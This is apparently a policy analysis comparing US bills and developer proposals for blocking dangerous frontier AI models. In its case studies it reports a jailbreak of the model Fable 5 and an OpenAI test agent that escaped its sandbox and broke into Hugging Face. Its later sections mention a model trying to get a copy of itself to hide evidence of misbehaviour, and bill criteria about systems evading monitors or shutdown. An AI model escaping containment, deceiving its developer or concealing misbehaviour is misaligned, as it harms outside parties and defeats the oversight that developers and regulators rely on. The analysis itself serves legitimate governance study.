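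Another remedy is to add a general clause for any other comparably severe danger, with a list of factors that officials must consider. These might include how many people the model could hurt, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether people can already get the same help from other models. The last factor would have mattered in June, because officials would at least have had to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done.

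Listing the factors officials must consider still leaves them a lot of discretion, because they can decide how much weight each factor gets. But a developer could see which factor had counted against it, and a court could check whether officials had considered every factor on the list.

### Companies that write rules for their rivals

Rules can also be bad because companies have shaped them to serve themselves instead of the public, a problem called regulatory capture. The drafters of technical rules depend on experts in the technology, many of whom work for the companies the rules will govern. An established company can then ask for requirements that it already meets and its rivals can't afford.

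Fixed rules can burden open-weight developers more than others. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within 24 hours. Anthropic could comply by switching off its servers, but a company that publishes weights could never comply, so the law would in effect ban open release of any covered model. The requirement has a real safety rationale, since nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has made this argument, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The argument also favours companies that sell hosted models, including his own, but that doesn't settle whether it is right.

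When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks and others later warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* accused the company of a "regulatory capture scheme". In July more than 50 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models.

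Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that he also called less capable open models "a public good" and said that banning American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments. He still called for tighter controls on advanced chips and other things that could make powerful models dangerous.

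This answers the charge that Anthropic wants a ban, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can gain from rules that fall well short of a ban, and his praise was for the less capable open models. The proposal's thresholds are better evidence in Anthropic's favour. According to Quartz (2026), the law would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only to models above 10^25 FLOP. That would exempt nearly every start-up and cover Anthropic itself. It would also cover large companies that publish their models' weights, and they might find the requirements much harder to meet than Anthropic would.

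There is some evidence that industry practice influences which laws pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state AI proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Lobbying could explain this, but legislators may also have copied existing practice because nobody had tried anything else.

Discretion is open to capture as well. Another review of Davis's book, Albert Reiss's *Discretionary Justice* (1970), calls the history of regulatory commissions "a history of their co-optation". The Washington Examiner piece warns that officials will reserve the best models for favoured insiders. Officials can do that most easily when they decide which institutions get a model, as Commerce did in June with Mythos 5.

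A company that shapes a rule in its own favor can benefit for years, but the rule is public, so rivals can read it and fight it. Anyone can work out who would gain from the thresholds in Anthropic's proposal. By contrast, outsiders still can't tell which of Anthropic's June promises Commerce had insisted on. Capture is therefore easier to detect in rules than in discretionary decisions, though not necessarily easier to reverse.

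Weil and colleagues propose a remedy that would suit the dispute over open weights. The law would generally exempt open-weight developers, but an agency could restrict them if it showed that their models materially increased a specific risk, that milder measures were inadequate and that the restriction went no further than necessary. The agency would have considerable discretion in judging these conditions. But because it would have to prove they were met, a hosted-model company couldn't get its open-weight rivals restricted just by pointing out that nobody can recall published weights.

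### Confining, structuring and checking discretion

Davis accepted that officials need some discretion and asked how to keep them from using it unjustly. He wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion. He recommended confining the rest, by limiting what officials may decide, and structuring it, by controlling how they decide within those limits. He also wanted someone else to check their decisions. According to Reiss, Davis relied mainly on rules to confine discretion, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it.

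A law on AI could limit the blocking power to frontier models and severe harms, require officials to publish their reasons, and let a court or a second agency overturn their decisions. Each measure would restrict favouritism without requiring Congress to predict the next danger. Together they are probably the best answer to the claim that governments must choose between a rigid list and an official with unlimited discretion.

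Davis also wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". If a law makes officials explain only the models they block, they can still spare a favoured company without explaining anything. They should also have to say why they left a comparable model alone. A police force couldn't write reasons for every card game it ignored, but an agency could do it for every frontier model because so few are released. That small number also means that writing rules takes more effort per release.

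Remington describes what can happen when officials don't explain such differences. In 1969 the police in Madison, Wisconsin, let students hold a dance in one street and later tried to stop another dance nearby, citing a city ordinance. A three-day riot followed. He thought the way officials had made the decision frustrated many of the students, who knew that the city closed streets in richer areas for sledding and block parties. The officials still had discretion under the ordinance, but citing it let them act as if they had none.

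Reiss was less impressed by Davis, complaining that the book never explains how to find the right amount of discretion and offers no before-and-after evidence that its safeguards reduce injustice. He guessed that openness was the most important safeguard and also the easiest to evade, since officials can hold a public hearing and settle the matter in private. An official could likewise agree on the real terms for an AI model by phone, then publish a careful finding about hacking risk. Published reasons wouldn't prevent this, but they would make it harder, because the official would need a finding that outsiders could believe.

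Reiss also argued that rules can create discretion, because an official with many rules can choose which one to apply. Davis admired the more than 4,000 pages of federal tax regulations, which thousands of employees had written over several decades. An AI agency that tried to write rules as detailed would have far less time, and more provisions would give its officials more grounds for stopping a company they disliked.

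Davis wanted agencies to turn their experience into published rules as cases accumulated. For AI, officials could use a general clause to block the first model that posed an unfamiliar danger, and explain why. After a few such cases they would know enough to write a rule, which would then replace the general clause for that danger. Officials may not want to give up discretion, so the law could set a deadline after which they could no longer use the general clause for a danger they had already identified. That would make them write rules for known dangers and leave them free to deal with new ones, although rules written to meet a deadline may be poor.

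## What the proposals in Congress and from developers would allow

Two AI developers and several groups of lawmakers have proposed what the government should be able to do about a dangerous model. Most of them worry about the same things, chiefly hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developers' control. They disagree more about who should decide whether to stop a release. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency in charge could not block a model just because its own officials thought it dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would leave that decision to the Secretary of Commerce. OpenAI proposes that the government test every frontier model before release, but the developer could release it whatever the tests showed.

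### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) published its framework on 10 June, two days before Commerce restricted its models, so the framework was not a response to that order. It would require developers above its thresholds (10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending) to assess the four risks that Amodei names: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

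Each developer would publish a risk report every six months, and a system card describing a model's abilities and limits whenever it released a significantly more capable model. Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer would have to start bringing in an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine the developer's best models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

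An agency would read all this and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards working.

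If the agency found a violation, it could seek a fine or bar the developer from deploying more models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists safeguards against misuse of this power. "Court enforcement" would make the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, although it might get a temporary order in an emergency. "Cabined discretion" would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. An equal-treatment rule would make the agency hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standard and ignore anything unrelated to their evaluation record or dangerous abilities. Developers could challenge the agency's remedies in expedited court proceedings.

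Limited discretion would make it much harder for an official to trade approvals for favours. A Secretary who disliked a developer could not block its model just by calling it dangerous, because the developer or the evaluator would first have to find the danger. The equal-treatment rule would guard against leniency towards favoured developers, because a blocked developer could go to court and ask why the agency had spared a rival's similar model.

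But an agency determined to stop a model with a clean evaluation could decide that the evaluator was not "sufficiently" qualified or had too little time, because officials would judge whether those standards were met. Anthropic also suggests that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. If the same agency held the blocking power, its own view of the risk would count as the evaluation, and the evaluation would barely limit its discretion. Congress could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate agencies.

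The framework also does not require the outside review before each release. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old, so a developer could launch a new model between reviews with only its own system card.

Anthropic describes the safeguards as options that legislators can mix and match, so Congress could adopt the remedies without the safeguards and create a broad discretionary power. Anthropic's later draft bill, which relies on injunctions, does include the court option.

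### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every model on time.

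OpenAI's plan is stricter than Anthropic's about timing, since the government's test has to start before the public gets the model. But if CAISI found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, CAISI could not stop the developer from selling it. The plan relies instead on other pressures, including annual audits and liability for severe harms. Khan points out that the plan states liability as a single principle and never defines "severe risk", even though several of its duties depend on that term.

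This plan, like the advisory role that Helen Toner prefers, gives officials no approval that they could trade for favours. But it leaves export controls in place, so Commerce could use a worrying result from CAISI to justify another order like the one in June, with better evidence than it had then and just as much discretion.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This emergency power covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

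The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly in numbers. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
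- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". People usually call a danger imminent when the harm is about to happen, but under this definition it may be enough that the risk exists now. A model that could help somebody build a weapon in three years arguably poses a present risk. A court might interpret the phrase as requiring more urgency, but the Secretary would have a respectable argument for the looser reading.

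The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but would not need the agreement of that official or of an outside evaluator. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary could also block a model that the organisation had just approved, which Anthropic's proposal for cabined discretion would prevent.

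The bill would limit the Secretary mainly through deadlines and requirements to give written reasons. In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

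Every order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions or the danger had gone. This would make it harder to use an order to extract an unrelated favour. Even if the Secretary made a cheap army contract one of the conditions, the developer could fix the flaw and demand that the order be lifted.

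The protection is weakest in the first 45 days. The June order lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order under this bill might never get past the provisional stage. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order followed. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish the decision to lift the order. That is more disclosure than there was in June, but a developer losing millions of dollars a day would still have a strong reason to settle in private.

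The bill does not require equal treatment of comparable models. The Secretary would report to Congress on the orders issued, but would not have to explain why a comparable model was not subject to one.

Another clause makes these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. This largely closes the export-control route, but officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter in June cited military-intelligence uses, which he might argue are a separate ground.

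The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from officials who want to expand their reach, but as training becomes more efficient, the law would miss a growing number of dangerous models unless Congress amended it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure, but only after a "covered incident". Rep. Lieu's office described the bill as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Secretary could not order either measure against a system only because it could cause such harm.

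The text is much broader in the range of incidents it covers. One kind of covered incident requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but the others require no harm. They include a system hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or entering a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover an AI office assistant that misunderstands its job and books the wrong meeting room. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so such a case should not end in a shutdown, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate.

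The bill's dollar thresholds are open to interpretation. The bill covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to a particular model, a model released in June 2026 would have no 2025 revenue to count, so the bill would not cover its developer until 2027 at the earliest. If it refers to all the company's large systems together, coverage could begin immediately. The Secretary must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, considering any factor the Secretary finds relevant. These updates could close that gap, but they also give the Secretary considerable freedom to decide which companies the law covers.

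An order under this bill would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to lift it when the danger had passed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would be denied if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. By the earlier calculation, an order with no end date gives an official who wants a favour more leverage than one that lapses after 45 days.

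### Approval before release, and outright bans

The American AI Security Act would create something close to a licensing system. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this review, with a possible extension of another 30.

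A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to deploy a model, so a recommendation would be much like an order. MeriTalk mentions no standard limiting what the agency may recommend. The NSA also uses frontier models. In the spring, officials worried that wider access to Mythos Preview would slow the government's own work, and a reviewer who shared that worry might find reasons to recommend a smaller launch.

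If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would keep officials from extracting concessions by delaying, but an overworked agency would let dangerous models through. Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different condition in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938). The bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties, which include supplying information about the system's training and design. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. An official enforcing the ban would check whether the developer had cooperated, which is easier than judging whether its model is safe. But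 a developer that handed over everything could apparently still deploy a dangerous model, so the ban does more to secure the government's access to information than to protect the public.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

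The ban's scope depends on how these criteria combine. Today's models already speed up AI research and can break into computer systems, so if any one criterion is enough, the ban would cover products now on sale. If a system must meet all of them, the ban might cover very few or none. Either way, Congress itself would impose the pause, and no official could exempt a favoured company. The new agency would have discretion later, when it decided what could resume. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans another bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

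### The main terms side by side

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Frontier models, with no fixed threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue | Covered foundation models, under Commerce regulations |
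| Trigger | One of four violations | None; a test before release | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | First release or substantial modification |
| Who decides | The agency, or a court if the agency must sue | The developer, after CAISI's test | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | NSA, through its recommendations |
| Remedy | Fines, a ban on further deployments, limits on models in use | No block | Suspension or restriction, including of internal use | Any proportionate step up to shutdown | No release until the developer follows the recommendations |
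| Time limit | A set period for emergency measures that no court upholds | Release if CAISI is late | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None | 30 days plus 30; release if the government is late |
| Challenge | Expedited court review | Not needed | Hearing at Commerce, then court after a final order | Reconsideration, then appeals court | None in MeriTalk's account |

### State laws and federal preemption

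The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly punish failures to disclose, and none gives an official a general power to block a model. A developer complies if it honestly describes a dangerous model, follows its own plan and reports what goes wrong. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law drops the ban and follows California's disclosure approach.

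The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. The Act would probably also bar states from requiring approval before release, because its audit clause mentions approvals. It might still allow an emergency shutdown power like the one California's governor wants, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas. The clause that makes the Secretary's orders the only way to block a model binds federal officials and not states, so a developer might satisfy the Commerce Department and still face an order from California.

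Trahan has since moved away from this approach. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill that would preempt weaker state laws but keep those that protect the public more, according to Broadband Breakfast. A week later, she had not released the new bill's text. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law at least matched the strongest measures in its own framework, and only for the functions that law covers. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before CAISI has working tests, developers could spend years subject to neither.

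### A disputed jailbreak of a released model

Roughly speaking, a company reported a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a popular model, and its developer replied that the flaw was minor.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could take such a model offline the same day if the Secretary decided that the flaw created a material risk of a billion-dollar attack, or of one that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Officials and the developer would argue about whether the risk was that serious, as they did in June, but this time the Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and what would end it. The order could also be narrower, for example by restricting only the model's use for security work.

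Anthropic's best-known defence, that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities, would be weaker under this bill. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so the results from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would not count. This limit makes sense because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. But without an equal-treatment rule, the Secretary could block one of several equally risky models and leave the others on sale. Anthropic could still argue that the vulnerabilities were already public knowledge, or too minor to contribute to a catastrophe.

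Under Anthropic's framework with limited discretion, the agency could not have acted on the report alone. It would have needed a qualified evaluator to find a significant risk after accounting for the model's safeguards, and Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator because it had invested in Anthropic. The framework also sets no timetable for an urgent review, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed online for at least several days. That would have been beneficial if the flaw was minor, but dangerous if it was as serious as David Sacks claimed.

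Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary's power to act would have depended on who had used the jailbreak. A model that hacks for a criminal is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which could count as a loss-of-control scenario even before the model does any damage. But the bill excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak while testing the model. The Secretary would probably have had to wait until someone used the technique outside a test.

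The American AI Security Act would have the government review models before release. The NSA would have had at least a month with Fable 5 before launch, and it might well have found a flaw, since the British testers got malicious answers within hours. As MeriTalk describes the act, however, it includes no separate power to deal with flaws found after release. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer decide at every stage whether to block a model.

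### The Hugging Face breach

The breach in July is a different test of the proposals, because the attacker was an AI agent that its developer had only partly released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, to measure how well they could do it. The agent escaped the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face.

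The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover this case, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and this one began during a test. It also applies only to technology that a company offers to others, and the unreleased model was not on offer. The government could answer that the released GPT model was part of the agent. It could also argue that the testing exemption ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". OpenAI would reply that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define.

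The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably did not have this breach in mind. Their reason for the exclusion was sensible, since developers should try to provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory and would do less of it if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion should apply only to conduct that stays inside the test environment. Adding a few words to say so would bring an escape under the bill and still protect ordinary testing.

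The FRONTIER Act comes closest to allowing action. It covers development and internal use, and it treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even during a test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill, notes that three of its four kinds of incident require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report one. But to issue an order, the Secretary would have to find a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. An agent's break-in at one company does not prove such a risk. The Secretary could argue that an agent able to escape a test and attack an outside company might attack a power grid next, and reasonable people would disagree about whether that risk was "material".

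The bill lets the Secretary tie a restriction to missing safeguards, so an order in this case could have forbidden tests of this kind until OpenAI had isolated them properly, without shutting the company down. OpenAI said after the breach that it was adding stronger protections to its training and evaluations. An order would have let the government check those protections before the tests resumed.

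Of the proposals that name both hacking and loss of control, Anthropic's framework handles this case worst. OpenAI might not even have had to report the breach. The framework's list of reportable incidents covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The breach probably fits only the last of these, and only if the agent deceived OpenAI. Under the framework's limited discretion, the agency could not treat the attack itself as grounds for a remedy. It would have to wait for a finding, in a risk assessment or by an evaluator, that the model posed a significant risk, and the next risk report might be months away.

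Congress could close this gap and keep most of the protection against favouritism by adding a fifth violation, for a model that attacks a system outside its developer's control. An official can check whether such an attack happened without judging how dangerous the model is, and the rule would apply equally to every developer.

The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's blueprint both centre on release, so neither would have helped in July. The NSA or CAISI would have examined the model only when OpenAI was ready to sell it. The Sanders–Casar bill is more relevant because its pause would cover development as well as release, and an agent that breaks into a company's systems seems to meet the bill's criterion on unauthorised access.

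### Prospects as Congress changes hands

Every bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Proposal | What exists | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill text; November revisions only in summary | Before House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill text | Before the House Homeland Security Committee |
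| American AI Security Act | Introduced bill | Before two House committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill text | Introduced in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced bill | Introduced in both chambers |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline and discussion draft | Not introduced |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill | No published text | Under negotiation when last reported |
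| Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals | Policy papers | Not legislation, though Anthropic has circulated a draft bill |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed a SAFE AI Act that promises "targeted emergency authority." That phrase could describe either a narrow rule or a loose standard, and it does not specify which officials would hold the power or what would trigger it. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models.

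The Senate negotiators have published even less. According to Stan, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were discussing a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a government power to block unsafe releases and a right to challenge a block in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. In January, Thune will lose the majority leadership and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, so any agreement they reached will need support from the senators who next control the agenda.

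Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan will be in the majority from January, and it is unclear whether Obernolte, who will then be in the minority, will support her version. Lieu wants his bill passed before the session ends. If it is not, he will be better placed than most sponsors to revive it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest leadership post.

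The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A blocking power will therefore need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature. His administration already controls releases without a statute. One like the FRONTIER Act would give it a clearer power but impose deadlines, require written reasons and limit its use of export law. Supporters of a blocking power could also split over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The September Senate draft would do so, while Lieu has said he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

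## Who decides that a model is too dangerous

Whatever trigger Congress writes, someone has to decide whether a particular model meets it. Even if the law sets an exact figure, such as 50 deaths, someone has to predict whether the model could cause that many. If that person is biased or badly informed, even a narrow law will work badly.

### Five possible judges

The job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous could go to the developer, a private evaluator, CAISI, an intelligence agency such as the NSA, or a political appointee such as the Secretary of Commerce.

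| | Expertise | Access | Secrecy | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Complete | Publishes what it chooses or the law requires | Loses revenue if it finds a danger |
| Private evaluator | Strong, but few groups have it | Whatever the developer agrees to | Publishes, subject to confidentiality terms | Needs the developer's permission, and sometimes its money |
| CAISI | Strong, with a small staff | Voluntary agreements | Has stopped publishing its assessments | The White House |
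| NSA | Strongest on hacking | Voluntary, under the June executive order | Classified | The White House, and its own use of the models |
| Political appointee | Relies on advisers | Whatever agencies and companies pass on | Gives reasons only if the law requires them | The president, lobbyists and rival officials |

The developer has the best information about its model but also the strongest reason to find nothing wrong. Anthropic accepts in its framework that "self-assessment is not enough" and wants private evaluators to check its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from one such evaluator, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised similar access in September, and in November his company signed agreements with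 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of that promise. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other staff.

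Evaluators are in a weak position to demand more. In September, over 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees. Transluce's chief executive signed it in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that limit it to the models, safety documents and researchers OpenAI has pre-approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Transluce may sensibly have preferred limited access to none, but developers can set most of the terms because they can refuse access altogether.

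Reviewers also have little time. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than a human researcher's.

CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but a budget of only about $15 million this year and no power to make anyone follow its advice, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding. More money would only partly help CAISI, because the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress (FedScoop).

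CAISI is also exposed to politics. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, although its judgement of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still became public in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that this could alter or mute its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it influence and money. (CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the proposals for its future mostly use the old one.)

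The NSA has deep expertise in hacking and access to classified intelligence. However, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), its director decides when to share the agency's assessments with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore face a finding that it isn't allowed to read.

Some secrecy is necessary. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on those tests in particular (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). But the Atlantic Council argues that the criteria for restricting a model should be public even if some technical details stay classified.

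Political appointees usually know the least about the model. Transformer describes the June order against Anthropic as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the order, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. That is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to Congress that CAISI was responsible for the analysis.

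But there is a good argument for having specialists find out what a model can do and an accountable appointee decide whether to act. Specialists can establish that a model breaks into a test network one time in five. Whether that is too often depends on what people, and any hospitals that rely on the model, would lose without it, and specialists have no special authority to settle that. If a Secretary gets it wrong, Congress can question him and voters can punish the president who appointed him.

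### CAISI finds, BIS enforces

The Atlantic Council proposes separating safety reviews from the power to restrict models. CAISI would carry out the reviews, using threat data from CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. BIS could restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI, so a warning from a rival company or a call from the White House would no longer be enough by itself.

BIS could still spare a favoured developer by declining to act on a finding, so the law would need to make it explain such decisions publicly.

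The separation is also weaker than it looks, because the Secretary of Commerce is in charge of both bodies. CAISI's next director will remember what happened in April. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, but that department's Secretary would answer to the same president. Requiring CAISI to publish its finding and the main evidence would probably protect it better, because an official who wanted a different answer would have to get specialists to sign a finding that other specialists could check.

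The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep those agreements voluntary. A developer worried about a finding could withdraw, and BIS would then have no finding to act on. The Atlantic Council therefore says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

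Congress could require developers to hand over their models for testing, but some of the most useful evidence lies outside the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents. If disclosing them could have led to the product's removal from the market, OpenAI's lawyers would surely have advised it to share less.

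A legal duty to report, with penalties for silence, would recover some of that information. It would work better for events that are easy to define, such as a break-in at another company, than for an engineer's suspicion that something is wrong. The law could also make candor less risky by giving a developer that reports a flaw in its own model time to fix it before any block, unless the danger was immediate.

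### Can a test score be the trigger?

If a test gave a clear result, it would matter less who ran it, and Congress could write the passing score into law. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that today's tests are far from clear enough for that.

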